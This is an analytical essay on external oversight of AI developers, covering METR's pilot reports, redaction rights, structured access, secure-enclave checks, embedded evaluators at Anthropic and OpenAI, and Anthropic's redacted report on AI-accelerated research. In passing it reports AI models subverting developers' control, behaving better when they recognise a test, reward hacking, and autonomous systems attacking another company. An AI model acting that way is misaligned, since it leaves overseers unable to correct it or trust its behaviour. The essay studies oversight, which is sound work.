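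This can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose that 100 companies start such an assessment and 40 of them have a serious weakness. Twenty of those 40 leave after reading their private reports, and so do 6 of the other 60, perhaps because they are short of staff. The public report covers the remaining 74 companies and correctly gives the number with a serious weakness as 20, or 27%. Among the companies that started, the figure was 40%, but readers could not work that out from the report.

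With four participants, such a calculation is impossible. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Most of METR's staff might not know either, because METR restricts the identity of a developer whose unreleased model it is testing to the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). A company missing from the report may never have been asked, may have declined, or may have withdrawn after a bad result.

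The option to leave probably affects the report even when every company stays. A company can still leave while it is deciding which of its facts METR may publish, and METR knows this. If METR insists on including an embarrassing fact, it may lose the company's whole contribution, so omitting that fact is often the sensible choice, and many such omissions make the report gentler.

There is still a decent case for letting companies withdraw silently. The pilot was voluntary and had no established model to follow. If METR had promised to announce every withdrawal, a company that left for a mundane reason would have looked guilty, and cautious lawyers might have advised against joining at all. The public learns more from a report on four willing companies than from no report. But this case weakens once the main companies have taken part and know what to expect. A modest improvement would be to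 publish how many companies started, without naming those that left.

### Goodwill and unflattering claims

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. But the companies provide it with large amounts of free model access, and only they can let it see their unreleased models and internal records. A comment beneath METR's online summary of the pilot made this point: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator."

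METR acknowledged that the need to keep good relationships influenced the pilot. It was one reason for offering silent exit, and it led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

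Careful authors leave out weak, irrelevant claims, but doing so more readily when a claim would annoy someone introduces bias. METR did not say that it had also left out flattering claims of this kind, and its stated reason for caution gave it no motive to. If an evaluator publishes half of its borderline favourable observations and a tenth of its borderline unfavourable ones, the companies will look better than the evaluator thinks they are. Redaction could make this worse, because a company that withholds the evidence for an unfavourable claim makes the claim harder to defend.

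A regulator or a customer would most like to know which company is behind the others. A report on the industry as a whole, without comparisons between companies, omits this and lets the weakest participant share the reputation of the rest. METR may have judged, probably correctly, that no company would risk coming last in a voluntary exercise.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others could repeat, and said future pilots should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. There are good reasons to believe METR. It volunteered nearly everything critics could say against the process, and its conclusions did not reassure the companies, since it expected the danger it had studied to grow substantially within months. But METR's assurance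 addresses only whether the published claims are true. It doesn't settle the harder question of what readers would have concluded if they had also seen the claims and details METR left out.

The editorial independence of the pilot also did not extend to METR's other work. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the text, and METR repeated its warning that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. That November, OpenAI agreed to narrower terms with another evaluator, Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, under which OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding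 is unfavourable.

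## Structured access and the embedded evaluators of 2026

Developers often justify redactions by the risk of misuse, but that risk is much smaller when the reader is a vetted evaluator working on the developer's computers. Structured access lets such an outsider examine a model or internal records without receiving a copy or the right to publish them, so an overseer can see more than the public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though on quite different terms.

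### Proposals for structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes an alternative to releasing a model for anyone to download. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and people use it under restrictions they can't remove by modifying or copying it. Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and in this sense every chatbot customer has structured access. But a developer that controls access can also give a safety researcher more access than a customer gets.

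In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined how the access researchers need depends on what they are studying. Prompts and replies are often enough to check whether a model gives dangerous advice, but researchers have to be able to train the model to check how easily further training removes its safeguards. Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a separate interface for researchers, with more options than customers get.

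Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need still more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's weights and other internals, so the auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to defeat the safeguards instead of guessing, and can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which are often the only way to find out what a developer has left out. For example, METR learned of the possible training pressure on Claude Opus 4's chain of thought by asking Anthropic, and might not have found it even after months of querying the model.

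In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time with limited non-public information, much as outside testers already do. The auditor has to rely heavily on what the company says, so the result supports only modest confidence. At the second, the auditor sees more internal information and examines how the whole company manages risk, so the conclusions depend less on what the company chooses to say. The third requires still deeper access and supports higher confidence. At the fourth, the auditor checks continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and the result should be reliable enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommended the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general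 and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, which relied on the company's good faith, falls a long way below the fourth level.

### Technical ways to check without revealing

Some checks don't require either side to show its secrets to the other. Suppose an evaluator has written a set of test questions about biological weapons. It doesn't want to give them to the developer, which could train the model to pass, and the developer doesn't want to give the evaluator its weights. They can use a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

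1. The two sides agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and outputs only the total score. Both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor issues a signed fingerprint of what it has loaded. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only this program in this enclave can decrypt them.
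4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases the score with a signature. The enclave then erases the weights and the questions.

If the hardware is sound, the evaluator knows that this program produced the score from the files supplied. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves, though, so the hardware may not be sound. The score also doesn't show that the developer supplied the model its staff use, or that the evaluator asked the right questions. Hiding everything except the score makes faulty tests harder to catch, because evaluators often discover them by reading what the model wrote.

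To help with the first of these gaps, a developer can also publish a cryptographic commitment to a model, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to any answer, showing that the committed weights produced it. An overseer could use these proofs to check that a company is selling the model that an evaluator tested. The proofs take far more computation than the answers themselves, so for large models it may be more practical to let a trusted inspector rerun a random sample.

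Neither technique can show that a set of files is complete. An enclave could prove that a search of 10,000 incident records found four cases of sabotage, but not that the company hadn't left out another 2,000 records. To find those, someone has to know how the company keeps its records and ask questions it may not want to answer. This is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators in the company.

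### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

METR described its earliest work with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude, as informal pilots that provided no meaningful oversight. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that those findings would influence a release.

For some years after that, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, listed three problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Models can be dangerous while still in internal use, as METR had already pointed out in January 2025. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by querying a model.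 And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the final version to have caught it.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. In the passage Gyges quotes, the team is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The two companies then had to turn these promises into contracts.

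Researchers had already suggested what such contracts should contain. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating disputes. It also recommended that the first assessments cover at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

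### What the evaluators may examine

METR published a statement of its approach on 14 October 2026, and Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day. Anthropic says METR's six-person team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and it likens the evaluators to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic also gave them equipment and a workspace.

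Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. An evaluator with a narrow task may well need less access. A specialist in biological risk, for instance, has little use for records of how agents behave on the company's servers. But a narrow task seems a weaker reason to limit what an evaluator can publish about its findings.

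OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and divided the work among them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will test four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control
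- strong tests do not bring such behaviour out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model and read monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

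Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. Transluce has six weeks for the review, starting in early December. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

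OpenAI calls all four "embedded assessors", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The six-week pilot also falls far short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended, though Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

One advantage of a narrow scope is that an evaluator can show that a specific claim is false, whereas a general look around a company may produce only an impression. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes building assessments around verifying developers' safety claims. Cotra doubts this is the right starting point. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses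 about what could go wrong and gather new evidence.

OpenAI's four claims for Apollo are fairly demanding, and an error in the third would be embarrassing. But if a developer chooses both the claims and the records, an evaluator could confirm every claim and still miss the company's worst problem. METR's freedom to set priorities reduces this risk, but only within the training run it has agreed to study.

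### Refused requests and conversations with staff

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is one of the better clauses in any of the agreements, because if OpenAI declined to show the transcripts from a particular week, readers would know and could ask why. Under most of the earlier arrangements, they would never have known that the transcripts existed.

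Apollo's terms restrict conversations more tightly. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to raise it under those conditions. METR had more freedom in 2025, when it could contact Anthropic's employees privately.

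Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

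The attestation rule is reasonable because people misremember things and repeat rumours, and an evaluator's report carries more weight than office gossip. But the rule works best for matters that leave records. Evidence about whether managers discouraged a test, or whether staff privately doubted a result, may exist only in conversations.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In her view, employees are the people who tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

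OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access may affect the result. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it couldn't assess. A long list would be among the more informative parts of the report.

### Redaction, delay and veto

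Under METR's stated approach, a developer may redact non-public information from METR's text, and METR may tell readers that the developer did so and whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic accepted these terms and also gave up its veto, a point Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic describes the redactions it has the right to require as narrow, but within three weeks it had used that right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative in an assessment of AI research at the company.

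OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, it can say that it remains confident in a conclusion but that readers no longer have enough evidence to check it. This improves on METR's spring pilot, in which METR did not individually note redactions that left its own conclusions intact.

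Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is separate from management, but nobody outside OpenAI's governance decides the dispute.

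The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will have access to at least one. OpenAI's motive is understandable, since the results could reveal what it is about to release. But Apollo and METR have both argued that the risk from internal models is a main reason to give outsiders access. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its users twice as often as the released one, it can publish only the figure for the released one.

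The Safety and Security Committee would see both figures, because Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings. This is how structured access is meant to work. A body with a mandate to oversee the company gets information that the public does not.

OpenAI's agreements also allow it to request delays in publication. In September, it had published seven principles for outside assessments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they included time for a company to fix the problems assessors found before they became public. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the manufacturer time to repair it before attackers can read about it.

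That reasoning makes sense if Apollo discovers, for example, a phrase that reliably switches off a monitor, because publishing it immediately would mostly help attackers. It is weaker for a finding that training has made a model deceptive, because attackers can do little with that fact and customers might want to know it before they buy. A delay without a fixed end could also become a veto, even if the contract doesn't include one.

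### Payment and independence

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR takes no company money either, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

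These rules deal with the obvious conflict, in which an auditor softens a report to keep a client, but other ties remain. Apollo has repeatedly carried out joint research with OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing the kind of covert behaviour that Apollo will now look for. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but the episode shows how close an assessor and a developer can become. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do at least include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

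Gyges holds METR to the standard of financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under that standard. The standard may be too strict for a field with so few qualified people, many of whom know each other. But readers have more reason to worry about personal relationships when they can't see the evidence.

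### Whether readers should trust the evaluator instead

The most serious objection to structured access is that it shifts the problem of trust instead of solving it. If evaluators can see the evidence but have no right to publish it, the public has to trust them instead of the developer, with little more evidence to judge by than before.

How much an evaluator's endorsement should reassure readers depends on how often the evaluator catches false claims. Suppose that one in five safety claims is false. A careful evaluator rejects 90% of the false claims and none of the true ones, so out of 100 claims it endorses 82, of which 2 are false. A lenient evaluator also accepts every true claim but rejects only 40% of the false ones, so it endorses 92, of which 12 are false. The careful evaluator's endorsement therefore reduces the chance that a claim is false from 20% to about 2%, while the lenient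 evaluator's reduces it only to about 13%, and readers can't tell the two endorsements apart if the evidence is missing.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for others to judge them, and she gives METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR published a methodology but not its prompts or code, and she believes a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as she could. Redaction rights limit how often an evaluator can publish this much, and they are most likely to prevent it when the evidence concerns training methods or unreleased models.

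Defenders of structured access reply that the realistic alternative is no access. No law forced OpenAI to admit Apollo or Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, but he is still glad the work is happening. The record partly supports this argument. METR had no right to disclose anything about GPT-4, but later gained the right to tell readers when Anthropic has removed something important. An evaluator can also do some good without publishing anything, as METR did in 2025 by asking questions about training.

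But the reply takes the developers' consent as fixed, when a legislature could require access and set the terms. It also assumes that limited access is always better than none, but limited access could be worse if the public or a legislature mistook it for real oversight and stopped asking for more. Gyges suspects that this is the purpose of the arrangement at Anthropic, which he says looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The published terms don't support that suspicion, because a company that only wanted a favourable verdict would have little reason to let METR announce that evidence was missing. Still, people could mistake limited access for real oversight whatever anyone's motives, and a label such as "embedded assessor" makes that more likely when the assessor has six weeks and a list of approved contacts.

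On balance, moving trust to the evaluator is worthwhile, because METR and Transluce have much less to gain from a favourable verdict than the developer does. It would be safer if a second evaluator could examine the same evidence and disagree. But OpenAI has given its four assessors largely separate tasks, so one will rarely be able to notice that another has misread the records.

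## The redacted report on AI research speed at Anthropic, and Parliament's request for it

Redaction removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. The second question is more worrying because a model that helps build a better model could start a cycle, called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation arrives sooner than the last. Overseers would then have less and less time to examine each model before its successor replaced it.

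METR published its answer on 5 November 2026, together with a review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in August. Later that month, a committee of the British Parliament asked for the parts Anthropic had removed.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever. On 12 September, a month into the work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, the Associated Press reported (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

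METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees. Anthropic also shared internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and its staff's use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which also includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

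Anthropic told METR the dates on which models became available to most of its employees. These dates proved very useful because they put models that the company never releases on the same timeline as the public ones, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was keeping back at least one such model, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best at the time.

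Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no chance to. This matters less for a study of speed, since a growth rate can be calculated from test scores alone. But Anthropic supplied the scores, and METR couldn't check them by rerunning the tests on those models.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so readers can't assume the result would have been embarrassing. Still, Anthropic presumably had a fair idea of the split when it cancelled the check. Readers know about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it.

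Bot Mutiny relays two other disclosures from METR. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers some reason to suspect that it described these redactions more mildly than it wanted to.

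### How METR arrived at a factor of two

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

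The public part of the case rests largely on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the later rate would bring nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

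That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the calculation. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With every developer's models included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models have also started to run out of benchmark questions they can't answer, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

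When METR added unreleased internal models to its data, the estimate rose from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that from the public models alone, someone could have argued that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no change in the underlying pace. He had always doubted this, but considered it a respectable position until the internal models were added.

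METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure it called a subjective guess. On the simplest reading, the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more.

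In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure conflicts less with a factor of two than it seems to. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The project now takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 0.54, of its original time, so it goes about 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the waiting would remain. Whether Anthropic will keep accelerating therefore depends on what its employees still wait for, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of that.

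### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reported that it could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR had read all the removed material but could not restore any of it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers.

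METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, to show readers where the gaps were. Bot Mutiny lists the main things METR had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These items differ a lot in how much they would help a rival and how much an overseer needs them.

The intermediate measures are presumably figures for the steps between giving researchers an AI assistant and ending up with a better model. A benchmark score measures only the combined result of those steps. If researchers ran three times as many experiments but learned half as much from each, they would learn 1.5 times as fast overall. The decline in what they learned per experiment would be a good reason to expect the acceleration to fade, but it would not be visible in the benchmark trend.

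Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power, so the obvious remaining explanation is better use of that power. An estimate of algorithmic progress would test this directly. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is strongest here, because the details could lead competitors to methods worth copying. A single annual rate would reveal much less, although rivals might still learn from it how much improvement they were missing.

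The finding about bottlenecks matters most to a legislator. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. If this is right, governments have little time to prepare, but readers can't see the analysis behind this finding. They might want to know, for instance, whether METR considered a shortage of chips, or of senior researchers to decide which experiments to run.

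Outsiders could also compare Anthropic's forecasts of future models with what happened, and learn how well the company understands its own progress. A forecast loses most of its commercial value once the model comes out, so Anthropic could publish it then without losing much.

There is fairly direct evidence that the redacted material mattered for oversight. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After seeing the data, METR settled on about 2 times. Some of that change surely came from the benchmark scores, which METR could publish, but METR ranked much of the redacted evidence above them.

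METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together, so the redacted passages may not contain clear proof of anything frightening. An outsider who read every page might end up more confused. But when evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends more on who interprets it, which makes additional readers more valuable. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

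METR described what was left out better than it did after the four-company pilot. It promised to describe, in the table or the text, every redaction that was important for its conclusions. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The descriptions are therefore vague in places, probably most of all where the redacted information is most interesting.

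### Whether these were "narrow" redactions

On 15 October, two months after METR began this work, Anthropic had described its redaction rights as narrow. METR's note does not name the contract that governed the assessment, but it links METR's right to tell readers about redactions to the approach METR had published on 14 October, and the terms match that approach. By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under an older arrangement that gave Anthropic a veto, and they expected different terms in future.

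Anthropic seems to have stayed within the redaction rights that METR had accepted. Those rights are narrow in that they cover only non-public facts, not METR's conclusions. In practice they allow Anthropic to remove nearly all the evidence, because nearly every interesting fact inside an AI company is non-public. Anyone who took "narrow" to mean that little would be removed had good reason to be disappointed three weeks later.

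Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

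His argument has some merit. If AI is already improving dangerously fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up is unlikely to make the public safer, and Anthropic's reason for withholding them is consistent with Amodei's call for a slowdown. The company would also want secrecy if it cared only about beating its rivals, but neither safety nor competition is much of a reason to withhold the material from an overseer who would keep it secret.

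### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The companion review was about a different kind of withholding, in which a company publishes a carefully worded sentence but not the more informative version.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in that version and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

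Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

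Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its best guess, but it was nearly useless for judging how close the company was to the threshold, because it gave only an upper limit. It would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (a figure invented for this example), the chance that the true acceleration exceeded 2 would be about 0.4% with a central estimate of 1.2 and about 46% with one of 1.97. Anthropic believed that its estimate erred on the high side, so a fairer figure than 46% might be one in three, but an overseer would certainly want to know about a one-in-three chance that the company had crossed a safety threshold.

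Rounding like this can mislead when a company's duties depend on which side of a threshold a number falls. It is usually harmless otherwise, as when a company with no threshold near 1.5 describes 1.47 as "less than 1.5". For Anthropic, a doubling that plausibly owes much to automated research can make a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report compulsory. A public reader told only that the company was below 2 could not tell that this duty might be about to apply, or might already apply.

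The public wording also omitted Anthropic's doubt. In the private version, the company gave a best estimate and said it might well be wrong, but in the public version it stated that it had not yet reached a factor of 2, as though it had clearly measured this. Readers could have guessed that the estimate was uncertain, but not that Anthropic itself thought it plausible that it had reached that factor.

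The result is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could also decide whether it is crossed. The definition compares today's pace with research done without AI's help, whereas METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 compares it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers could already use AI. If AI had made them 10% faster during that period, 1.9 times the baseline would be about 2.1 times the unassisted pace, which is above the threshold. The figure could also be too high, since METR noted that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

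In Anthropic's favour, the company didn't hide that research was accelerating. Axios reported signs of this in August, and the LessWrong post noted that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly. In September, Anthropic gave a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz mentions. Someone who followed all this would have had a rough idea of the trend, but "at least 1.5" and "not yet 2" don't show how close to 2 the company thought it was.

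Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish the comparison, which a company determined to hide the difference would be very unlikely to do. But METR's review came about twelve weeks after the risk report, and until then the public had only the less informative sentence.

In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking acceleration short of full automation. By August, Anthropic had added a section on this and revised its threshold for the automation of AI research, changes to which METR's criticism may have contributed. By November, the argument had moved on to whether the acceleration had already reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment, read her METR colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that it had. Her view goes further than METR's official one, but it concerns the situation in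 November, while METR's review concerned the models of 15 July.

### The committee's letters

Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of backbench MPs who scrutinise government and industry. On 27 November he wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for METR's complete report by 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, says Byrne wrote that Anthropic could instead explain each redaction separately.

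Anthropic did neither. White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She called the findings serious and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because that information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described it as a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

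White gave one reason for all the redactions, though they covered subjects as different as algorithmic progress and forecasts. A list explaining each redaction would have let the committee see which protected a method and which protected something less valuable. She also didn't explain why a reason for keeping information from competitors should apply to a committee of MPs. Perhaps she assumed that whatever the committee received would become public, since committees publish most of their evidence.

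In a letter sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for the unredacted report on a confidential basis by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also said that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

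The accusation that Anthropic puts competition first is weaker than the request for the report. The refusal alone doesn't show this, because a developer that sincerely feared a race would withhold the same details. But Byrne is right about confidentiality. Once he had offered it, Anthropic could no longer argue that publication would be harmful and needed an argument about the committee itself, for example that MPs would leak the report or could not store it securely.

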